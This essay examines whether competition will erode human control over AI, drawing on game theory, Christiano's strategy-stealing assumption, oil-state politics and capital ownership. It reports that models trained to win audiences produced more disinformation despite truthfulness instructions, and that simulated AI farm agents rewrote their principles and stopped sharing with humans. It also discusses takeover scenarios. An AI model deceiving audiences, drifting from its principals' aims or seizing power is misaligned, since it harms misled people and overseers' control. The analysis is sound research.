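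In the hardest version, no choice could have saved everyone without outside resources, so it is not purely a collective-action failure. Adding a common fund of 100 units made it possible for everyone to survive. The fund raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in 10 of 40 runs. The ozone treaty similarly used money to make joining worthwhile for countries that would otherwise have lost by it.

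### Models trained to win an audience

In the experiments above, competition changes which strategies people use, but it can also change the models themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and the models were trained on the winning messages. El and Zou then used another AI model to check for falsehoods and other harmful content.

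The harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After one kind of training, the Qwen model's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the exception, the Llama model's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The paper's headline figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one training run with a rise in harm from another, so the gain and the change in harm from the same run are a better guide.

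The trained models served their sellers' wish for more sales but disobeyed the instruction to be truthful, so they were only partly faithful. The people they misled were outsiders, as in a race to lower standards. The experiment did not test whether sellers would also lose if they all trained their models this way. It supports the disempowerment argument by giving a reason to doubt that faithful agents would stay faithful under competition, which resembles Davidson's worry about customers who prefer flattery.

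Yet deception seems to have contributed little to the success. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that an honest one would have lost, those pitches would account for only about 0.3 of the 6 percentage points above an even split. Unless the checks missed a lot of milder exaggeration, a seller could have discarded the misleading pitches and kept nearly all of the advantage.

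## What it costs to keep serving people under competition

The sellers in El and Zou's experiment would have lost very little by being honest. If companies and states also lost little by keeping people in charge of AI, competition would give them little reason to stop. Premise 1 of the disempowerment argument is that competition rewards principals who give AI more authority and review its decisions less, so the strength of the premise depends on how much principals lose by holding back.

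### Two ways for competition to go wrong

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. In the first, a collective-action failure, competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative, as when two countries would both prefer smaller arsenals. An agreement can fix this because nobody wants it to continue, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. In the second, competition favours some aims over others, so the parties with the favoured aims gain from it and have no reason to stop. He thinks "Meditations on Moloch" does not distinguish adequately between the two.

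To see the difference, suppose that in the two boards' game, Board B now cares only about speed and sees no benefit in catching errors.

| | Board B keeps review | Board B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Board A keeps review | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Board A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Each board still drops review whatever the other does, and Board A still gets 2 when it could have had 3 if both had kept it. But Board B now gets 3 when both drop review and 2 when both keep it, so it would refuse the agreement that Board A wants. Better negotiators and stricter inspections would not help unless Board A could offer something else that Board B valued more.

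Carlsmith also separates the work people do from the aims that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves what they care about. He expects AI to outcompete people at almost every job in the long run, but this need not matter to people's aims if AI does the work on their behalf. He then sets aside any disadvantage that comes from making AI pursue its principal's aims at all, since alignment research tries to reduce it. This leaves any disadvantage that comes from the aims themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the cleanest way to express the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment* if alignment is solved. But it leaves out part of that paper's argument, because institutions that no longer needed people's work might neglect them even if serving them took few resources.

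### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think that good aims carry no competitive disadvantage. The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad aims does to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much influence, which they can later use for whatever they want. Christiano intended this as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it always holds.

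The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would build factories, earn money and defend its property, and so would an AI working for human happiness. The two would differ only in what they eventually did with their wealth.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a civilisation of "locusts", which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. The paper-clip maker would rather keep the matter for paper clips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against such waste, but the locusts would refuse because they value the consumption itself.

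Carl Shulman had already argued that people who want to fill the universe with happy lives could keep up with locusts. They could expand at nearly full speed and start creating those lives only after reaching the last accessible galaxies. Their probes would need extra instructions about what to do at the end, which Shulman thought might slow them by a trillionth. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a tiny disadvantage would not have unlimited time to build up. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

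Shulman's strategy works by postponing the benefits. People on Earth can postpone luxuries, but they need food and clean air in the meantime. They also need to keep enough control to claim the benefits later. Premise 1 is about what must be given up to keep that control.

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- One party refuses to lie, cheat or steal, and its rival does not.
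- The most competitive strategy involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which one party wants to avoid for its own sake.
- One party must protect fragile human bodies, and its rival has nothing comparable to defend.
- One party doesn't care what its successors will want, so it saves the expense of checking them.
- Some values are easier to persuade people of than others.
- A less cautious party moves faster, even though it makes mistakes by its own standards.

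The last item is closest to the original case of the two boards, which drop a review they both value. An agreement for everyone to slow down could still help a careless party that regrets its mistakes, but it would not help a party that doesn't care what its successors want, because that party has nothing to regret.

When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that he had picked the rivals that make the assumption fail. It would be surprising if no possible set of aims had an advantage over good ones, and competition may never produce rivals with the advantageous aims. But he sees a steady pressure towards locust-like aims, because anyone who starts to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge.

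The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments below *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, which a rival AI can exploit, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand. Christiano answered that the user doesn't need to direct the strategy. In his example, the user tells the AI to make money and ensure that the user remains in control of the company and its profits, rather than to start a car company because car companies are profitable.

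That answer works only if the AI understands what its user would count as being in control. Christiano himself worried that people might give their resources to an AI whose aims differ from theirs because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### How fast a frugal rival pulls ahead

In his 2021 exchange with Andrew Critch, Christiano argued that people who spend some of their wealth on themselves would lose ground slowly. By his estimate, someone who saves 95% when the average savings rate is 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

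Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, your own wealth has grown by a factor of G^(0.95/0.99), so your share has been multiplied by

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

With G at 10,000, this comes to 0.69, so you lose about three tenths of your share, not half. You would lose half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Christiano's figure is closer if people spend part of their wealth, not just part of their income. Suppose others keep 99% of their wealth each time the economy doubles and you keep 95%. The economy doubles about 13.3 times as it grows 10,000-fold, so you end up with (0.95/0.99)^13.3, or about 0.58, of your original share.

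The correction strengthens his point, because the decline is slower than he said. Under the first assumption, you would also be about 6,900 times as rich as at the start. An economy growing 3% a year would take about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, and one growing 30% a year would take about 35.

The same formula applies to anything that slows growth, including human review. The table shows what happens to a small group if its wealth grows more slowly than everyone else's while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

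| Group's growth rate compared with others' | Share left, compared with its starting share | Growth of the group's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 40% | 4,000-fold |
| 75% | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and as comfortable as they are today would take very little of a much larger economy. His argument is strong for that kind of spending, but it doesn't address how much growth a company gives up by having people review its AI's decisions. If the company consults its owners only before major changes, as Ryan Greenblatt proposed, it may be in the first row of the table. If people have to approve every transaction while rivals act in milliseconds, it could be in the last. Premise 1 is therefore much more plausible for detailed supervision than for the owners'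 power to set a company's goals and replace its AI.

The calculation also assumes that people keep what they own. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the four-point difference in his example would. He expected competition to cause harm mainly through a race into space with insecure property rights, or through war between blocs that saved at different rates. Under the formula, a state whose economy grows 10% more slowly than its rival's loses ground gradually, but it could lose everything at once if the rival became strong enough to invade.

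### Critch's reply about small advantages

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early stages, when groups that care only about power might overtake the rest before anyone stopped them. The efficiency-minded subculture in his story of two cultures is such a group. Each advantage it brings is too small to provoke regulation, but Critch thinks the advantages are no longer tiny when added together.

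They would have to be fairly large to do so through growth alone. By the table's formula, if a rival grows 1% faster than you, at 5.05% a year instead of 5%, you lose only about 9% of your share while the economy grows 10,000-fold. For Critch's story to work, the rival would need a bigger advantage, or a small one that brings something decisive such as military superiority.

Christiano asked why the subculture, which loves power for its own sake, would outcompete people who care about human flourishing, since they can also invest their money to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence is often to invest in the subculture's companies or copy their methods, which makes such companies more common. These companies then work together easily because they share one simple aim, and they have a reason to hide where things are heading. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion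 that groups with unified values might outcompete mixed ones because they coordinate better, and that AI might increase this advantage.

Christiano answered that copying explains how the subculture keeps a lead but not how it got one. He also doubted that its companies would favour one another, as he had about the widget makers. Critch expected them to find deals that profited both sides, but companies that serve people could make the same deals, so the deals give no special advantage to companies that don't serve people.

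Christiano's argument about wealth is stronger than Critch's. An investor who buys shares in a ruthless company still owns the shares, and a culture that adopts a faster production method can still decide what to do with the product. Critch's story is more convincing where people can't separate a method from its aim. If the faster method is to stop asking directors or voters what they want, a culture that copies it also gives up its way of guiding its companies by its own values.

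### When competition produces kindness

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition need not eliminate everything people value, since competition produced those values. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species survive instead of one perfect one. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising against it, which limits its advantage.

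Millidge explains human values in a similar way. Groups whose members cooperate tend to defeat individuals who fight alone, so affection and friendship help people survive. Anger helps too, because it makes people punish cheats. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" summarise what usually benefits people who will meet again and can't calculate every consequence. He thinks a society of many AI systems might arrive at similar values for the same reasons, and might cooperate even better because its members could read each other's internal states.

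He expects this only if the agents have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, remember past conduct, communicate well, and lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them. AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than the rest, and others might calculate so well that they never need general rules.

The condition of roughly equal power is the most troubling for people. Millidge's mechanism rewards kindness towards those who can return a favour or join a coalition, and people who no longer did useful work might not be able to do either. Humans evolved affection under competition and still keep billions of farm animals in poor conditions. AI systems could similarly develop friendship and honesty among themselves and leave people out. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that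 people could take part in the AI systems' society, but he says he doesn't have good answers.

### Trading agents that share beer with people

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested whether AI agents would keep serving people when doing so brings the agents no benefit. He simulated 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, each run by an AI agent that followed a short written list of principles. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. In each round, every barley farm met a hops farm, and the two could combine their crops to make beer. Each agent saw the other's principles before deciding whether to do so. It then chose how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

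After each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Each new farm inherited its principles from an earlier farm, and farms that had invested more were more likely to pass theirs on. In each round, every farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles based only on the latest results, and every agent revised its whole list to include what it had learned.

Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each of four sets of starting principles. The table shows the average results over 100 rounds.

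| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send humans at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who won't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Share less and trade more freely when others stop sharing | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Farms that simply shared soon fell behind farms that kept more for expansion. Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped. The strictest rule raised the share that went to humans, but it prevented so many useful trades that humans got hardly more beer than under the milder rule. The most successful agents, which Chassang calls pragmatic, applied the strict rules only while the farms were sending humans more than 40% of their beer on average. Below that level, they traded with anyone who shared at all.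 They also sent humans 30% instead of half when a partner made no commitment to share.

A simple version of the model shows why strictness can backfire. Suppose strict farms send humans half their beer and trade only with each other, which leaves selfish farms to trade among themselves. If a third of the farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a partner a third of the time and invests everything it makes. A strict farm finds a partner two thirds of the time but invests only half, so both kinds expand at the same rate. Once more than a third are selfish, the strict farms decline. If they sent humans only 5% of their beer, they would not decline until about 49% of the farms were selfish.

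Sharing declined under all four sets of principles. By the last 20 rounds, the farms that began with one of the first three sets were sending humans only about 6% of their beer. Chassang connects this to a theorem that, over an unlimited time, strict farms make up almost none of a population in which principles change very rarely but never stop changing. This could take an enormous amount of time, since by his formula a single selfish farm among 50 that trade strictly and share half has about one chance in 400 million of taking over. The farms in the experiment changed within 100 rounds because the agents kept rewriting their principles, and Chassang notes that there are many more ways to weaken a commitment to people than to rediscover it.

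That matters for faithful agents, because their principals could forbid them to rewrite their own aims. Shulman made the related point that space probes' instructions need not mutate as genes do, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. Selfish farms would still expand faster if someone created them, but the others would not drift towards selfishness on their own.

The experiment also shows a limit to Millidge's argument. Friendship and honesty can spread because they help a group succeed, but sending beer to humans helps no farm. Even so, agents that depended on trade with each other could keep up a rule that benefited outsiders for a while, though only because each agent saw its partner's real principles. Chassang acknowledges that companies might struggle to prove that their AI follows its published principles without revealing trade secrets. He also says the approach cannot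 work if production becomes so concentrated that producers no longer need to trade. The humans in the experiment received beer but had no say in how the farms ran, so the results concern whether people would be provided for, not whether they would keep control.

### When the rivals want different things

Arms races and overused commons are good precedents only if all the rivals would prefer some available alternative. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid annihilation, and all ten users of the fishery would have earned more by fishing less. In such cases, honest advisers, inspections or contracts might bring about an agreement. The naval race before 1914 may not fit, because Germany was trying to challenge British superiority.

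The AI developers of 2026 seem closer to the curable kind of competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted some losses to slow down, then asked for limits that would bind their rivals too. A company that valued speed for its own sake would have had no reason to do this. A developer would be more like the new Board B if it rejected such limits even when it could verify that everyone else would obey them.

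The precedents are also misleading when the people who would lose, like a cartel's customers, are not parties to the agreement. Selfish farms might all sign a treaty that ended wasteful competition between them, but they would have no reason to include a promise to send beer to humans.

Chassang compares rivals that can't be bargained with to antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Doctors try to detect infections early, avoid weak doses that let resistant strains spread, and keep some drugs in reserve. He suggests containing misbehaving AI agents quickly and keeping some models out of general use, so that other agents can't adapt to them.

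Carlsmith's remedy for locust-like aims is to stop anyone from creating AI systems with these aims, or to limit how far those systems can grow. He thinks the best futures probably require such constraints but finds them frightening, because whoever enforced them would need great foresight and power over everyone else. A government that could prevent every company and country from building a forbidden AI could also use that power to suppress its critics.

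## Who loses, and whether the loss can be undone

Premise 5 of the disempowerment argument is that people cannot regain authority once they have given it up. Most losses in arms races, fisheries and tax competition were less serious than a permanent loss of authority, because the people who suffered them could still vote, strike or refuse to fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Whether a loss meets the second condition depends on how much leverage people still have.

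### Why governments have needed their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's leverage has come largely from being useful. Governments get most of their revenue from people's work, so they gain by keeping people educated and productive. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools under autocratic rule. Both became democracies about two generations later, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute partly to the state's need for capable citizens.

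Governments also need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An AI faithful to the coup's leaders would have carried out the order. Making AI systems more loyal to whoever commands them therefore removes this safeguard, unless they put the law above their commanders.

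Being useful has never fully protected people. Slave owners depended on enslaved people's labour and still denied them almost everything. People don't always need to be useful to be protected either, since rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet been able to run its economy and army with almost none of its people.

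### States that live on oil

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. In the usual account, which Ross (2015) explains in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, people who pay heavier taxes tend to demand more say in government. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, pay for public services and reward potential rivals, so fewer people make that demand. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, simulated taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, but a windfall did not.

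Comparisons between countries mostly point the same way. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil went with less democracy overall, though the link varied between regions and with countries' institutions. Ross reports that autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. During the 1970s, many governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to collect money that foreign companies used to take. The timing suggests that oil's effect depends on how much of the money reaches the ruler.

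Haber and Menaldo (2008) dispute the link. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change*, and according to Ross, the result changes once the model allows oil's effect to differ after 1980. Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, but only after the nationalisations.

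Researchers still disagree. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global pattern. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade earlier. Ross is a party to this dispute, but he has a good answer to the suspicion that dictatorship leads to oil production rather than the reverse. Oil companies explore less in undemocratic and violent countries, which would tend to hide a link between oil and autocracy.

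There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocracies survive since the late 1970s, but the evidence on whether it weakens democracies is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states are therefore a limited precedent, because Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence they already have, while people in oil states have mostly failed to gain it.

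The effect also seems to be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil output per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. But the countries were still much less democratic than those without oil.

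People in these countries regained some influence as the oil money ran short. Revenue from AI might never run short, so a government that lived on it could avoid giving influence back to its people. Such a government could also do without the soldiers and officials that oil states still need. AI could therefore make a government more independent of its people than oil does.

Oil states have human rulers, who have often grown very rich. These countries are a precedent for power concentration, and their rulers are hardly faithful agents of their citizens. Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have little say in government, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

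### When one repair weakens another

If people lost influence over the economy, they might use the state to recover it, or use culture to put pressure on both the state and the economy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that no longer needed human workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that made it easier to replace workers elsewhere.

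Fixing one institution can also shift the burden to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens AI systems process and urges governments to act before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but this tax would also give the government revenue that doesn't come from its citizens' work.

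Culture presents a similar problem. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. More direct democracy would restrain the government but leave it more exposed to whatever had manipulated the voters.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why economy, culture and state wouldn't instead keep each other healthy, since they start out in fairly good condition. A simple calculation suggests that either could happen. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, each point lost in the economy costs them k points of political influence, and each point lost in politics costs them k points in the economy. Their total economic loss is then

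10 / (1 − k²).

If k is 0.5, the loss settles at about 13 points. If k is 0.9, it settles at about 53, and if k is 1 or more, it keeps growing until people have nothing left to lose. Gains would spread in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the connections exist, but a runaway loss requires strong connections, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

Davidson expects people to keep their influence over culture as long as they have most of the money, because AI systems that produce films or news would have to please human customers. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want. For example, he says that anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they could control this influence too.

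Owning an AI may not help people much if each owner just wants to make money. As one commenter noted, people already produce clickbait for profit. A faithful AI could make its owner's content as addictive as possible. If every owner's AI did the same, the owners would have to live in the resulting culture along with everyone else. That would be a collective-action failure even though every AI had obeyed its owner.

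### Owners of capital and everyone else

Davidson's main economic objection is that people would still own capital. If AI does all the work, human wages disappear and income goes to the people who own the companies, machines and land. AI systems might earn their own wages, but he expects competition to push these down close to the cost of the computing power that runs them. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. A commenter replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than they spend and build up lasting advantages.

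Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects economic power to become highly concentrated. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, suggests why this concentration might keep growing. He cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If a large fortune grows at 10% a year and a small one at 6%, the ratio between them triples in 30 years. Good AI advice might make up for a lack of expert managers, but it could not give people with small fortunes access to investments open only to the rich.

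Three replies challenge the idea that ownership would keep people in power. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares future owners to the landed aristocrats who held almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. If aristocrats owned an entire economy worth 100 and other people's factories increased its value to 1,000, the aristocrats' share would fall to 10% even if they sold no land. Davidson thinks AI advisers could find the new industries and invest in them on their owners' behalf. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people, so the example shows how one group of owners can lose to another.

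Kulveit replied that property depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Workers can also punish confiscation by going on strike, which people who lived entirely on dividends couldn't do.

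Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the income. This would free people from relying on a new government payment every year, and it would spread ownership widely. But a government that could repeal the law or seize the investments would still have power over the recipients.

The third reply is that many people cannot invest in the most valuable companies. The same commenter observed in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though they could already buy shares in Google's parent company. Anthropic has since gone public. On 20 November, it closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, some of them sold by existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). The company had considered reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individual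 investors, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026).

Buying the shares gives the public a claim on income, but little control. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, describes a five-class share structure in which new investors "pay but don't decide". This structure could protect the company's stated public purpose from shareholders who want only profit. It also shows that someone can own part of an AI company without having any influence over what its AI does.

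Other commenters pointed out that restrictions on investors would exclude AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions favour the humans who have access to the best investments. These replies are therefore stronger arguments for power concentration than for the disempowerment of everyone.

Everyone else would then depend on a few owners and governments. One commenter predicted that some of these would rather spend resources on something else than on keeping people as they are, and would, for example, make everyone live as a computer simulation to save money. Davidson replied that supporting everyone alive today would be very cheap, even if each person could have up to eight children. The low cost makes generosity more likely, but people who depend on generosity have no remedy if it ends.

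### The tax office that collects for the king

A few owners could also lose power while keeping their titles and wealth. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the monarch had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The office still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides how much people pay or where the money goes. Similarly, AI systems might earn income in people's names while those people have almost no say in how to use it.

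A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II was overthrown in 1688, and his successor accepted tighter limits. After revolutions in America and France, later British kings gave up most of their remaining power when Parliament asked for it. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

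On this reading, faithful AI is reassuring because it would not rebel against its principals, though other people could still use it to overthrow them, as Parliament used its army against the king. Charles I also needed the people who defeated him. He had to recall Parliament in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. In a largely automated country, AI would do the work, so rulers would not need ordinary people as Charles needed Parliament.

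The same commenter also thought persuasion could play a role. The French court read Voltaire, though he challenged its privileges, because few writers were as witty and even fewer of those flattered the aristocracy. AI might similarly produce the most engaging arguments for giving power to AI. But the commenter thought a small share of AI systems, perhaps as little as 1%, could make equally engaging pro-human arguments, so people would hear good arguments on both sides. That depends on people being able to choose what they read, and on someone paying for the pro-human systems.

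Another commenter argued that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. They were useful to the great landowners because a royal court could settle disputes without a war, and landowners could remove a king who became too unpopular. When kings gained real power, that reason for keeping them disappeared. The argument from indispensability might likewise apply to human officials, who might keep their authority only while companies and other institutions found it useful.

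The violent episodes fit the objector's account of how the largest transfers of power happened, but Kulveit's reading better fits what followed. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, though the legal power to do so remains. Monarchs have also stayed rich without recovering their old authority, which gives some support to premise 5. But their loss lasted because other people gained the power and had good reason to defend it. Faithful AI systems would have no such reason to keep power from their principals, so a lasting loss would probably require either other people who defend what they gained, or institutions whose AI serves aims that nobody in charge can change.

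### Time to respond

Davidson thinks people should mostly leave this problem for later, when they will understand it better. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also predicts that the remedies will be largely political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

Both arguments assume that people will still have enough leverage when they decide to use it. If their leverage fell by 5% a year, they would lose half of it in less than 14 years. American and Soviet leaders took 23 years to agree on missile limits, and Canada closed its cod fishery only after the stock had collapsed. People learn more by waiting but may lose leverage, so it makes sense to secure protections early if they would be hard to win later, such as a legal right to replace the AI systems that run public services.

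A crisis might also come early enough to help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by provoking strikes, protests or new laws while companies and governments still needed many people. People would be in the most danger if they stayed comfortable until they had little bargaining power left.

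### Compared with what people have now

Majorities do not reliably control their societies even without AI. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, courts and property law might stop them, and those protections also shield minorities. Wealth was concentrated long before AI, and some companies already ignore the law. Critics of the disempowerment argument can therefore say that most people never had the kind of control that AI is supposed to take away.

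*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes a still bleaker view of democracy, arguing that the failure to hold economic power to account is part of how modern democratic states work, and that democracy therefore cannot provide meaningful control over AI. This goes too far, because voters have obtained safety rules, pensions and taxes that many owners opposed, and two thirds of each house of the US Congress can override a presidential veto. But majorities that include few powerful people often fail to get their way.

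The size of the loss depends on how much influence people had to begin with. Suppose that when most voters want a law and most large companies oppose it, the law passes within ten years in 30% of cases. If AI reduced that to 5%, people would have lost most of an influence that was never reliable, but if the rate fell only to 27%, the argument that AI will disempower people would be greatly exaggerated. People who already live under a dictatorship have less formal influence to lose, though they may still have leverage as workers and soldiers.

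Nobody has figures like these for the effects of AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of laws, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The last is the most useful but the hardest to measure. Counting decisions could mislead, because a board that delegates every decision may still be able to change its AI's goals.
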